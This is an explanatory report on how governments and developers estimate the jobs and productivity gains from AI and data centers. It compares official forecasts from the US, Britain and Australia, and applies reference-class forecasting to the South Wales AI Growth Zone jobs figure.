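Data centers also create few permanent jobs for the money invested. Meta's project in El Paso works out at $33 million per permanent job, and Amazon's in Louisiana at $24 million. Intel's original plan for chip factories in Ohio came to almost $7 million per job, and chipmaking already employs few people relative to its cost. Much of a data center's budget goes on computer chips and other equipment, and that spending supports jobs wherever the equipment is made.

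The cost to the public can also be high. CITP, a British research center for trade policy, cites research on American data center deals worth about $10 billion, which received at least $811 million in tax reductions for an estimated 837 permanent jobs. CITP puts this at over $1 million per job, although those figures give about $970,000. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Skinner that the main benefit to a town is tax revenue, not employment, unless the town has given that revenue away. Abilene gave away most of its property tax.

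Industry studies can give much higher job numbers relative to the size of the building. One study for the Maryland Tech Council estimated that a typical data center of 800,000 square feet supports nearly 500 permanent jobs, according to *Data Centers are said to create jobs, but people need to know*, by the environmental group Nature Forward. The study's separate estimate of over 5,000 jobs during construction includes "secondary activity". If the permanent jobs also include some at other firms, they aren't comparable with the operating jobs in the table.

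### Where critics count too few

Some critics have instead underestimated job numbers. Action to Protect Rural Scotland said that the Cambois data center would employ only 100 people. It apparently subtracted 1,200 construction jobs and 2,700 indirect jobs from the government's total of 4,000, but that total was rounded, and the parts add up to 4,300. The House of Commons Library's *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026) gives 400 full-time jobs on site, four times the charity's figure, while still calling data center employment "relatively modest".

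It also suggested that officials assume each job creates up to six others. For South Wales, the department assumed about half an additional job for each one. Even QTS's figures for Cambois work out to only 1.7 indirect jobs per direct job, or nearly seven if only the 400 operating staff are counted as direct jobs.

Critics who count only a company's own employees can understate the jobs at its data centers, because guards and maintenance workers may be there every day but work for contractors. Microsoft reported 325 employees at all its Texas data centers in 2024 but expected 791 employees and contractors by the end of 2026. The second figure is higher partly because of growth and partly because it includes contractors.

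The low estimates for Britain rely partly on American data. Alexander (2026), in *Experts claim Teesside data centre job figures 80 per cent lower*, applied a model by two University of Southern California researchers to three data centers on Teesside and in Blyth. It predicted 80% fewer operating jobs than the developers had claimed. If the same were true at Cambois, the campus would have about 80 staff for up to ten data centers, or eight each. Filling one post day and night takes at least four full-time workers, so eight people could fill only two posts. That might be enough if the buildings share staff, but it looks low. The Commons Library's general figure of 150 is perhaps a more plausible lower estimate, but is still well under half of what QTS expects.

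Leaving out construction jobs can also make a project look worse than it is. Verdant reasonably left them out because it was estimating permanent jobs. But if QTS employs 1,200 builders for five years, that is 6,000 job-years, which the 400 operating staff would take 15 years to match. For an electrician in Northumberland, the construction work may be the more valuable part. It adds to employment only if that electrician would otherwise have been out of work, and West notes that companies look outside the area when they can't find the workers they need.

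Some of the work takes place away from the site. Latitude Media, which covers the energy industry, argues that most of the economic development from a data center comes from the power plants and grid connections built to supply it. Job counts usually include only on-site workers, so they miss these jobs. Janet Mills, the governor of Maine, used such a count when she defended a veto in her state's dispute over data centers, citing 800 construction jobs and 100 permanent ones at a project in the town of Jay. Adding the energy jobs would raise the total, but some of them may be jobs that would have existed anyway or that moved from other energy projects.

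## Official forecasts of AI's effect on growth and employment

Jobs building and running data centers are a small part of AI's effect on employment. Most of the effect will come from businesses across the whole economy that use the computing. Budget offices and finance ministries have to estimate this effect because it changes their tax revenue forecasts.

Official baseline forecasts have a different purpose from program figures. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes forecasts for the US Congress, is not trying to win support for a project. CBO (2026) says it aims for "the middle of the range of likely outcomes", so its forecasts should be too low about as often as too high.

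An inflated growth forecast also does wider damage than an inflated forecast for a single program. The program forecast mostly hurts one town, while the growth forecast lets a government commit to spending that its taxes won't cover. According to *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Congressional Budget Office figures imply that losing 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add about $300 billion to federal deficits over ten years.

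### One percent by 2036

CBO's AI adjustment, which it added to its forecast for the first time in February 2026, is also 0.1 points. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) explains that CBO assumes AI will raise the growth of total factor productivity in private nonfarm business by 0.1 points a year over the coming decade. Total factor productivity is the part of output that more workers and equipment can't explain. By 2036 the economy would be 1% larger than without AI, according to *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce* (Bove, 2026).

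The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) forecast includes a small gain in output from AI and no lasting rise in unemployment. *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects average economic growth of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036, because the workforce will grow slowly. It projects that unemployment will reach 4.6% in 2026 and return to 4.2% by 2032. The share of adults in the labor force is projected to fall from 62.5% in 2025 to 61.9% in 2036, but CBO attributes that to changes in the makeup of the population.

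This forecast reflects economic developments only up to early December 2025. In October 2026, CBO director Phillip Swagel said the office had detected an increase in total factor productivity. The next forecast, due early in 2027, will incorporate CBO's views on AI and show stronger growth, according to *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone* (Ma, 2026). The official figure remains 0.1 points until then.

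### From tasks to a growth rate

Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) describes one way to forecast AI's effect on productivity, using a framework by the economist Daron Acemoglu. The forecaster estimates the share of economic activity AI can affect and how much AI lowers the cost of that activity. Multiplying the two gives the gain if everyone used AI wherever it helped. Businesses take years to adopt a new technology, so the forecaster also multiplies by the rise in adoption expected over the period. Penn Wharton based its adoption timeline on the spread of technologies such as the commercial web and cloud computing.

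Suppose AI can help with tasks that make up 20% of what businesses produce, and cuts the cost of those tasks by 25%. Over ten years, adoption rises from 5% of the tasks to 25%. The gain is

0.20 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 1%,

or about 0.1 points a year. These inputs are invented, and other inputs give very different answers:

| Share of activity affected | Cost saving | Rise in adoption over ten years (points) | Ten-year gain | Added to annual growth (points) |
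|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 20 | 1.0% | 0.1 |
| 20% | 25% | 60 | 3.0% | 0.3 |
| 40% | 25% | 60 | 6.0% | 0.6 |
| 40% | 40% | 60 | 9.6% | 0.9 |
| 40% | 40% | 100 | 16.0% | 1.5 |

Acemoglu's own inputs, from 2024, gave less than 0.7% over ten years. Penn Wharton allowed for more affected occupations and got 1.5% by 2035.

The forecaster still has to convert productivity into GDP. Private business outside farming produces about 75% of American output, so an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth in that sector directly adds about 0.075 points to GDP growth. Higher productivity also encourages companies to invest in more equipment, which raises output further. Dynan and colleagues estimate that an extra 0.5 points of productivity growth a year would make GDP about 5% larger after a decade. At the same ratio, an extra 0.1 points a year would make GDP about 1% larger, which matches CBO's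 figure for 2036.

In this method, growth speeds up only while adoption is rising or the savings are increasing. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare this pattern to the light bulb. Once every building had electric light, output per hour stayed higher but stopped growing faster. Other technologies have effects on growth that last longer, such as the dynamo, which led to many further inventions, and the microscope, which helped scientists make discoveries. Multiplying today's tasks by today's cost savings leaves out these longer-lasting effects, so the estimate will be too low if AI also speeds up research.

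### Britain's £47 billion a year

The British government's best-known AI figure is much larger than CBO's. When the government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, it said AI could be worth up to £47 billion a year to the country over a decade. This is a best case that depends on very fast adoption. It comes from an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise productivity growth by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year if Britain fully embraced it.

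It is also easy to misread. £47 billion is 1.5% of £3.1 trillion, which is close to Britain's annual GDP, so it appears to be the extra growth from a single year. But each year's gain would come on top of the gains from earlier years. After ten years GDP would be

1.015¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 16%

higher, which is almost £500 billion a year. Someone who takes "£47 billion a year" to mean a steady benefit will imagine an economy about 1.5% larger, not far from CBO's forecast for the United States. Someone who looks up the assumption behind it will expect a gain ten times that size by the end of the decade. Only the last row of the table gets there, and it needs AI to make 40% of economic activity 40% cheaper, with complete adoption in ten years.

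The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the independent body that makes the government's official forecasts, is far more cautious. In November 2025 it cut its forecast for underlying British productivity growth from 1.3% a year to 1.0%, which lowered expected tax revenue by about £16 billion a year by the end of the decade. The best case for AI alone, 1.5 percentage points a year, is 50% more than the growth the OBR expects from all sources.

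### Australia's change of mind

Between 2023 and 2026, the Australian Treasury became much more optimistic about AI's effect on productivity. Its 2023 Intergenerational Report, which projects the economy and the budget forty years ahead, predicted that AI and robotics would hardly affect productivity, according to the Australian technology magazine Information Age. By September 2026 the Treasury was calling AI "the first substantive and credible productivity growth accelerant in almost two decades", the business news site Switzer reports. The treasurer, Jim Chalmers, planned to put AI "front and centre" in that year's Intergenerational Report.

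Michael West Media's *Treasury tips AI as key driver of productivity growth* reports that a Treasury brief behind the new AI chapter said AI could provide productivity gains of 1.2% a year by 2030, but warned that the benefits could take decades to appear. The article probably gives the total as AI's share, because the Treasury also assumes long-run productivity growth of 1.2% a year from all sources. A gain of that size from AI alone would be twelve times CBO's assumption. The Treasury had recently pushed back the date for reaching its long-run rate by four years, according to Mining Day's *Government's debt mountain will keep on rising under productivity rate, analysis shows*.

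Even the total of 1.2% by 2030 looks ambitious. Australia's central bank forecasts productivity growth of 0.6% to 0.7% through 2028, so growth would have to almost double in two years.

Chalmers has also used a number to promote AI. Rintoul reports in *AI is a 'Game-Changer'* that he welcomed an estimate by the Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, that AI could add more than A$116 billion to the economy over a decade. Like the British government's £47 billion figure, this estimate doesn't come with a job forecast.

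### What the White House expects

In the United States, the administration publishes its own baseline forecast alongside CBO's, and officials often go beyond it:

| Source | Period | Real GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| CBO | 2027–2036 | 1.8% a year |
| Administration's forecast | About ten years | 3.0% a year |
| Administration officials | 2026 | 3–4% |
| Kevin Hassett, economic adviser to the president | 2027 | 5% |
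| Actual, annual rate | Second quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |

AEI, a conservative think tank, compares the two long-run forecasts, which differ by 1.2 points a year. After ten years, that gap would make the economy 12% larger, which is twelve times the effect CBO expects from AI. CBO assumes that current laws stay in place, while the administration assumes that Congress will adopt its policies. The White House's baseline is therefore partly a forecast of what its own policies would achieve, as a program forecast is. American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* adds that the administration expects the recent productivity boom to last for ten years.

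Lawder and Cowan of Reuters reported the officials' forecast of 3% to 4% growth for 2026, and predictions that first-quarter growth could top 6% as companies invested in factories and AI data centers. By October, even optimistic Wall Street forecasters expected only 2.5% for the year. It is too early to judge Hassett's 5% forecast. In *Waiting for the Troika Mid-Session Review Forecast*, Chinn (2026) found in August that GDP was following the average forecast in an April survey of economists rather than the administration's faster path.

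In January 2026 the White House's Council of Economic Advisers credited AI-related investment with "1.3% of GDP growth" in 2025, in Bove's words. This must mean 1.3 percentage points, since 1.3% of the year's growth would be negligible. CBO estimates that the economy grew by 1.9% in 2025, so AI investment would account for about two-thirds of that. But the council measured spending on data centers and equipment, which doesn't show whether businesses produce more by using AI. Its figure is also gross, like most job forecasts. Many of the chips were imported, and GDP excludes imports, so the net contribution was smaller.

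In September 2026, President Trump spoke of "millions and millions" of jobs. That wording includes no date, unit or counterfactual. For comparison, CBO forecast in January that employers would add an average of 31,000 jobs a month in 2027 and 42,000 in 2028, or fewer than 900,000 over the two years, for all reasons. Trump could still be right over a longer period, but employment grows by millions in most decades even without AI.

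### The forecasters' record on productivity

The OBR is independent of ministers, but its productivity forecasts have still been too optimistic. Since its creation in 2010, it has repeatedly predicted that productivity growth would recover toward its rate before the financial crisis, and growth has repeatedly fallen short. The OBR made large cuts to its forecast in 2017 and 2025. Frankel's study found that governments tend to be too optimistic about growth and attributed part of the bias to politics. In the OBR's case, the more likely cause is that its economists expected growth to return to its earlier rate and were slow to accept that the normal rate had fallen.

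CBO regularly publishes an evaluation of its past economic forecasts, and it lists changes in the productivity trend among the main causes of large errors. Its forecasts were too low in the late 1990s, when computers and the internet sped up productivity growth, and too high after growth slowed in the mid-2000s. The administration and private forecasters made similar mistakes in the same periods. Forecasters do worst when a trend changes, and the main question about AI is whether it will change the trend in productivity.

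CBO also publishes ranges, which few program figures have. It gives a two-thirds chance that growth in 2026 will be between 0.5% and 3.9%. It gives the same chance that GDP growth, before adjusting for inflation, will average between 2.7% and 5.1% a year through 2036. That second range is 24 times as wide as the 0.1-point AI adjustment. Comparing GDP with the forecast in 2036 won't show whether the adjustment was right, because immigration, tariffs or a recession could easily have a larger effect.

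### What AI has done so far

Faster productivity growth in the United States is one reason for the optimism. Output per hour rose by about 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and by 2.4% a year after 2022, according to CSIS. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review written for the Federal Reserve, concludes that AI's effect on national productivity seems small so far. The pickup mostly began before generative AI spread, and most companies still use AI lightly or not at all.

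CSIS tested the AI explanation by comparing industries. If AI caused the pickup in productivity, the industries most exposed to it should have gained the most. None of six measures of exposure, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, predicted which industries cut hours after 2022 or raised productivity by 2024. The number of surplus workers an industry had kept during the pandemic did predict the cuts in hours. Companies that let those workers go, or don't replace those who leave, raise output per hour without any new technology.

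This is good evidence about the years up to 2024, when the industry data end, but it can't rule out a larger effect in 2025 and 2026, after AI had improved and more companies had adopted it. CSIS also cites a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of working people and machines harder. By that measure, productivity grew by only 0.07% in the year to early 2026. This is hard to reconcile with the increase Swagel says CBO has detected, though the two may cover different periods or use different adjustments.

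CSIS overstates what is at stake for CBO's forecast, though. It warns that treating the recent pickup in productivity growth as permanent could add $2.2 trillion to federal borrowing over ten years. By its own estimate, each 0.1-point error in annual productivity growth adds $300 billion, so reaching $2.2 trillion would take an error of more than 0.7 points. CBO's adjustment for AI is only 0.1 points, so if AI adds nothing to productivity, the error would add $300 billion. The $2.2 trillion figure is more relevant to the White House's forecast.

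Other economists disagree about how much AI has contributed. *Has AI Really Raised Productivity?* (Feng, 2026) cites an estimate by Jason Furman, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD sees no contribution, and calculates that total factor productivity fell in 2026. Their views differ by less than 0.1 percentage points a year, because Furman's half point is spread over more than six years.

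The effects on employment also look small. Carollo and colleagues found some effect on people early in their careers and on a few narrow occupations, but judged that most of the transition is still ahead. Open Forum's *Risks and opportunities* quotes an Australian employment department report that found no broad upheaval. But employment in the occupations most exposed to automation by AI grew more slowly than in other occupations between November 2022 and February 2026. That could be an early sign of displacement, but Mihov argues that American technology companies that blame AI for layoffs had simply hired too many people during and after the pandemic. A similar correction in Australia could also explain the slower growth.

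### Errors in either direction

Early gains could disappoint even if AI works well. Furman divides companies into those that have barely started with AI, those that have assigned staff to it without yet producing more, and perhaps 10% that have already made large gains. The second group's productivity falls while it is learning. Dynan and colleagues note that public resistance could slow adoption, and cite research showing that American output per person has grown at a fairly steady rate for 150 years, through electricity, cars and computers. If AI is another technology of this kind, the long-run trend already reflects gains from technologies like it, and a forecaster who adds AI's effect to the trend counts part of the gain twice.

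There are also good reasons to think CBO's forecast of 0.1 points is too low. The office made it before the rapid progress of 2026. Carollo and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms make AI models three times as efficient each year, and that new models can complete increasingly long software tasks. They also think AI is already speeding up research, and give the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, as an example. A forecast based on the cost savings measured in 2024 would leave out all of this. Furman adds that businesses use only a small part of what existing models can do, so productivity could keep rising for years even if the models stopped improving.

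A higher growth forecast wouldn't necessarily mean a higher jobs forecast. If productivity growth rises to about 2.5% a year, as Furman expects, but total output grows by only 1.8%, as CBO expects, total hours worked would have to fall by about 0.7% a year, or 7% in a decade. Faster productivity growth would probably raise output as well, as it did in the late 1990s, but output might not rise enough to keep everyone employed.

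Dynan and colleagues explore this in a set of scenarios, to which they don't attach probabilities. Each adds to the AI effect already in CBO's forecast:

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth (points a year) | Fall in number of workers | Who receives the extra income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 | None | Everyone, in proportion |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 | None | The top fifth |
| Some jobs disappear | 0.5 | 2% | The top fifth |
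| Major permanent job losses | 1.0 | 6% | Owners of capital in the top fifth |

GDP is the same in the second and third scenarios because the people who still have jobs work longer hours or become more productive. A forecaster could therefore predict output perfectly and still not know which of the two had happened. In the last scenario, growth is fastest and employment falls most. The 6% estimate for that fall may be too low. It seems to add a 2-point rise in the unemployment rate to a 4-point fall in the share of adults in the labor force. Applied to CBO's rates for 2036, those changes would reduce the number of workers by about 8%.

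Job losses would also reduce the gains to the budget, because governments tax wages and pay benefits to people without work. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) reports Yale Budget Lab estimates that a surge in productivity from AI would lower the 2035 federal deficit from 6.2% of GDP to 3.7% if employment stayed high. The improvement would be smaller if many displaced workers left the labor force.

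## How to adjust an official AI projection

A reader can adjust a new job figure for an AI program in six steps:

1. Find out who first produced the number, and from what evidence. A developer's plan is still a developer's plan after a minister repeats it.
2. Split the number into construction jobs and permanent jobs, and convert both to job-years.
3. Choose a reference class, meaning a set of completed, similar programs with known results.
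4. Choose a low and a high value for each factor that can go wrong: take-up, jobs per unit, additionality and duration.
5. Multiply, and state the result as an interval.
6. Write down what evidence would change it.

Step three comes from a forecasting method that researchers have tested, mostly on the cost of roads, railways and buildings.

### Reference-class forecasting

Reference-class forecasting, which grew out of Kahneman and Tversky's work on the planning fallacy, estimates where a new project would probably fall among similar past ones. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, retells Kahneman's story of a team in Israel that expected to need 18 to 30 months to write a school curriculum. When asked how similar teams had done, the team's curriculum expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished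 in eight years.

For large projects, the forecaster uses statistics from past projects instead of memory. Among 46 completed rail projects, Flyvbjerg found that half had overrun their estimated cost by 40% or more, and a fifth by 57% or more. A planner who wants a 50% chance of staying within budget should add 40% to the estimate, and one who wants an 80% chance should add 57%. In 2004, consultants applied this method to a planned tram line in Edinburgh with a base cost of £255 million. The promoter had budgeted £320 million, including a reserve. The method gave a budget of £357 million for a 50% chance and £400 million for an 80% chance.

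Jobs are a benefit, so the adjustment lowers the forecast instead of raising it. *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (Oxford Global Projects, 2020), a report for the British transport department, gives figures for 132 rail projects. Half produced less than 70% of the forecast benefits, and a fifth produced less than 36%.

The adjustment depends heavily on which past projects are in the reference class. When the consultants expanded the rail cost data from 46 projects to 355, the median overrun fell from 40% to 19%, while the 80th-percentile overrun rose only slightly, from 57% to 60%. They say 20 to 30 similar projects are enough for a class, which looks optimistic given how much the median changed.

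The main field test comes from Britain, which made the method compulsory for major projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that the average overrun fell from 38% to 5% after the change. Of the later British projects, 62% stayed within budget, against a target of 50%. Of the American projects, whose planners used another method, 53% did, against a target of 70%.

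The fall from 38% to 5% probably flatters the method. The 38% is an average for large public projects in general, but 35 of Park's 39 later projects were roads, which overrun less. In Flyvbjerg's data the average road overran by 20.4%, and the uplift for an even chance was 15%. Adding 15% to every budget would reduce the average overrun to

1.204 ÷ 1.15 − 1 ≈ 4.7%,

and Park's British roads averaged 4.66%. The method seems to have done what the arithmetic predicts, which is to make budgets more realistic without making roads cheaper. It was also much better on average than for any one project, since results ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over. Park left out canceled projects, and cancellations account for many of the missing jobs in the record of job promises.

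Other tests mostly favor reference class forecasting. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) found that it beat two standard techniques at forecasting cost and time. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles and found that this advantage held only when the past projects closely resembled the new one. A broad class mixes dissimilar projects, but narrowing it may leave too few for a reliable forecast.

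The review also describes a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, in which the method screened out some good dams as well as some bad ones, and the portfolio did no better overall. Sponsors can also defeat the method by adjusting their first estimate, as they can with a standard discount on job promises.

The best-known failure of reference-class forecasting is a Danish program to replace the country's railway signals. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* (Themsen, 2019) reports that managers used the method to set a budget of 23.6 billion kroner. They later expected to spend the entire reserve of 4.3 billion, finish at least nine years late and deliver less than planned. One bad result doesn't refute the method, which allows for some projects to fail, but Themsen argues that estimates stay political whatever technique planners use.

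Applying this method to job forecasts is an extrapolation. Cantarelli and colleagues cite a 2017 review that found no statistically validated research on how well the method works outside engineering projects.

### The South Wales figure

The government announced more than 5,000 jobs over ten years for the South Wales AI Growth Zone. Officials got that number by scaling up a developer's plan for Cambois. Swansea Bay News has since attributed "up to 5,000 jobs" to the zone's Bridgend site alone, although *600-job plan to transform old Ford site* (Smith, 2025) had reported a promise of around 600 there.

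The explanation from DSIT, the technology department, doesn't split the 5,000 into construction and operating jobs or say how long either would last. When an MP asked in February 2026 for such a split for every zone, Narayan gave only the overall total. The second step therefore needs an assumption. At Cambois three-quarters of the direct jobs were in construction, and the same split in South Wales would give 3,750 construction jobs and 1,250 operating jobs, including those at other firms. If construction jobs last three years and operating jobs all ten, the total is

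3,750 × 3 + 1,250 × 10 = 23,750 job-years,

or an average of 2,375 jobs at a time. The exact split matters little. Data Center Dynamics' *Large data center and energy park approved near Cardiff in Wales* gives five construction jobs for each operating job at a separate project, and that ratio would lower the average only to about 2,080.

The ideal reference class would be a few dozen finished data centers with records of both the jobs originally promised and their payrolls. Nobody seems to have published such a dataset, so the ranges below are assumptions based on other subsidy programs.

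The low value for take-up is 0.5, close to North Carolina's ratio of jobs created to jobs required. The high value is 0.9 because demand for computing is strong. The evidence from the sites is mixed. At Bridgend, the developer, Vantage, sought full permission for one data center and only outline permission for the rest of the campus, according to Bridgend County Borough Council. Another Vantage site, at Bro Tathan, has approval for up to 120 megawatts. In August 2026, the AI cloud company Nebius agreed to use Vantage's Newport campus, which Telecompaper's *Nebius, Vantage announce AI infrastructure deployment in South Wales* calls the zone's first announced commercial commitment.

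For additionality, the low value is 0.1, which is within Bartik's range for typical incentives, and the high value is 0.75, close to his team's estimate for very large ones. The timing at Bridgend supports a value near the low end. Vantage put forward its plans in 2024, and *Plans approved for new data centre at former Ford engine plant* (Smith, 2025) reported the first approval on October 6, 2025, six weeks before the government announced the zone. However, faster grid connections could still determine whether the later buildings go ahead.

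| Additional jobs at a time, ten-year average | Additionality 0.1 | Additionality 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Take-up 0.5 | 120 | 890 |
| Take-up 0.9 | 210 | 1,600 |

The adjusted estimate is therefore about 120 to 1,600 additional jobs, compared with the 5,000 announced. Before the allowance for additionality, it is about 1,200 to 2,100. Additionality affects the estimate most, because raising it from its low to its high value multiplies the result by 7.5, compared with 1.8 for take-up.

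The two middle results may be more likely than the extremes. A data center that already has permission and a customer will probably go ahead with or without the zone, so high take-up tends to come with low additionality. All four results are for the local area, and the Green Book's default assumption would reduce them to zero for the country as a whole.

A construction schedule would greatly improve this estimate. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Vantage reveals plans for 10 building campus at former Ford car factory*, Bridgend's ten buildings could take 10 to 15 years. If the whole zone opened steadily over the decade, half the operating staff would be in place on average. If 3,750 builders also worked throughout, the starting average would be 4,375 jobs instead of 2,375, and the top of the interval would rise to about 3,000. If each construction job instead still lasted only three years,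 the average would be 1,750 and the top about 1,200.

Staffing plans would help too, since the table uses the department's number of jobs per megawatt without adjusting it. The department's multiplier of 1.5 to 1.6 implies that about 800 of the 1,250 operating jobs are on site. A planned 80-megawatt data center in Newport was to employ 40 people, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Vantage build new 80MW hyperscale data center NGD campus Newport Wales*. At that rate, 800 jobs would require 1,600 megawatts, but the department expects only "hundreds" of megawatts. The 40 may exclude contractors, however, and some finished sites employ more people. Bahar and Wright, in *Data Centers And Local Labor Markets*, describe a Meta campus in Nebraska with more than 300 operating jobs.

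Research on American counties is a reason not to assume the local effect is zero. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) found lasting employment gains where data centers grew, with construction effects strongest in the short run. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* also reports local gains, though smaller than the industry claims. These studies estimate what a data center adds to a county, but they can't show whether a growth zone brought the data center there.

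### A baseline forecast needs a wider range

Reference-class forecasting, as Flyvbjerg describes it, corrects a forecast in two ways. It moves the best guess toward the average result of similar past projects, and it widens the range of likely outcomes toward the range of those past results. For job promises, the best guess has to move a lot because most of them are wrong in the same direction. The Congressional Budget Office has made large errors in both directions, so there is little reason to move its central forecast and more reason to widen the range around it.

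Suppose the office's past ten-year growth forecasts had missed by a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points a year. (The number is invented, and a reader would replace it with one from the office's published record.) Its forecast of 1.8% a year would then have roughly a two-thirds chance of being within 0.5 points of the result:

| Annual growth | Economy larger after ten years by |
|---|---|
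| 1.3% | 14% |
| 1.8% | 20% |
| 2.3% | 26% |

Nothing in the office's record justifies halving the forecast as if it were a North Carolina job promise. Doing so would give 0.9% a year, or 9% after ten years, which is well below the range.

The range for AI's effect should extend further above the office's estimate than below it. AI is unlikely to reduce productivity over a whole decade, but it could raise productivity growth by much more than the office's 0.1 points a year. A range of 0 to 0.8 points, again an assumption, implies an economy up to about 8% larger by 2036, compared with the office's 1%. Unlike a standard discount, which can only lower the forecast, this adjustment makes a higher result more plausible.

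An honest range for employment has to include losses even if growth is fast, as the scenarios by Dynan and colleagues do.

Some official forecasters have erred mostly in one direction. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility has tended to forecast productivity too high, which would normally justify lowering its central forecast as well. But the office cut that forecast itself in 2025, so subtracting its old average error could correct the same mistake twice.

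### Whether past programs are a fair comparison for AI

The case for using the record is strongest for data centers and other physical projects. Developers and ministers have the same incentives as in earlier projects, and construction jobs still end when the building is finished. Flyvbjerg notes that most projects use familiar technology but are new to the people planning them. He thinks these projects benefit most from a reference class. A data center in Bridgend fits that description because people have been building large data centers for decades, though the chips inside may be new.

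One objection to using this record is that AI may replace workers elsewhere. A chip factory or an insulation scheme can displace jobs by competing for workers and money, but its product isn't designed to do other people's work. A data center could employ as many people as its developer promised while the software running there eliminated many more jobs, or helped other firms grow and hire. Realization ratios from broadband and clean energy programs don't capture either effect. That is a good reason not to use the record to estimate AI's total effect on employment, but it doesn't make the developer's figure more trustworthy.

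Private funding is a better argument for optimism, but the evidence for it is mixed. Companies pay for most AI investment themselves, which gives them reason to check that customers exist. In the British review of projects before 2003, privately financed projects overran by an average of 1%, compared with 47% for conventional ones. But only 11 were privately financed, and among Park's later projects the privately financed ones did slightly worse. A developer also loses money when costs overrun, but usually loses nothing when a data center needs fewer staff than it announced. Foxconn's Wisconsin factory and Intel's in Magdeburg were private investments, and both fell short of their job promises. And if companies would have built anyway, their investment may not add to the number of jobs a government can claim.

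Because AI is changing quickly, a projection could turn out too low or too high. Demand may exceed the original plans, as it did at TSMC's site in Arizona, or operators may automate more of the work, which would make old staffing ratios too high. Flyvbjerg concedes that a reference class can miss outcomes without precedent. This limitation matters much more for a forecast of the whole economy in 2036 than for a forecast of how many technicians will work in a building that already has planning permission.

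The past record is therefore a reasonable guide to construction schedules, permanent staff and developers' promises. For economy-wide employment, it mainly supports wide ranges.

### What to publish beside a job figure

A government that wants others to be able to score its forecast has to publish more than a total. The table uses South Wales as an example:

| Item | Available for South Wales | What scoring requires |
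|---|---|---|
| Source | Cambois, scaled up | Both sites' capacities and the full calculation |
| Timing | "Over the next decade" | Expected jobs in each year |
| Type of job | One total | Construction, operating and indirect jobs separately |
| Counterfactual | None | Expected jobs without the zone |
| Uncertainty | "More than" | A low and a high estimate |
| Outcome | No comprehensive data | Annual payrolls and contractors' hours |

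Most of this has been done somewhere. Britain's transport department has published how far past projects of each type missed their forecasts, including shortfalls in benefits. Ireland's roads agency, TII, explains its method in *RCF guidelines for national road projects* and acknowledges that much of the international evidence may not reflect Irish experience. North Carolina reports on both failed and successful grants, and Estonia's OSKA publishes reviews of its own forecasts.

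Sponsors of large American transport projects with federal funding must submit a financial plan. In the plans that Park obtained, the sponsor's chief executive had certified that the contents were correct to the best of their knowledge. A developer's chief executive could take responsibility for a job forecast by certifying it in the same way.

Productivity figures need the same treatment. *Policymakers urged to scrutinise AI productivity claims* (Eichler, 2026) reports a warning from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank, that a single estimate can drive public-sector decisions worth billions of pounds even though the evidence is often weak. The institute found that most studies measure time or cost savings and ignore the quality of the service.

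Governments also have to keep the records behind their forecasts. Park could not examine the older British projects directly because officials keep such records for only about six years after the last entry. Under the same rule, officials could discard the calculation behind the South Wales figure in the early 2030s, several years before the end of the decade it covers.
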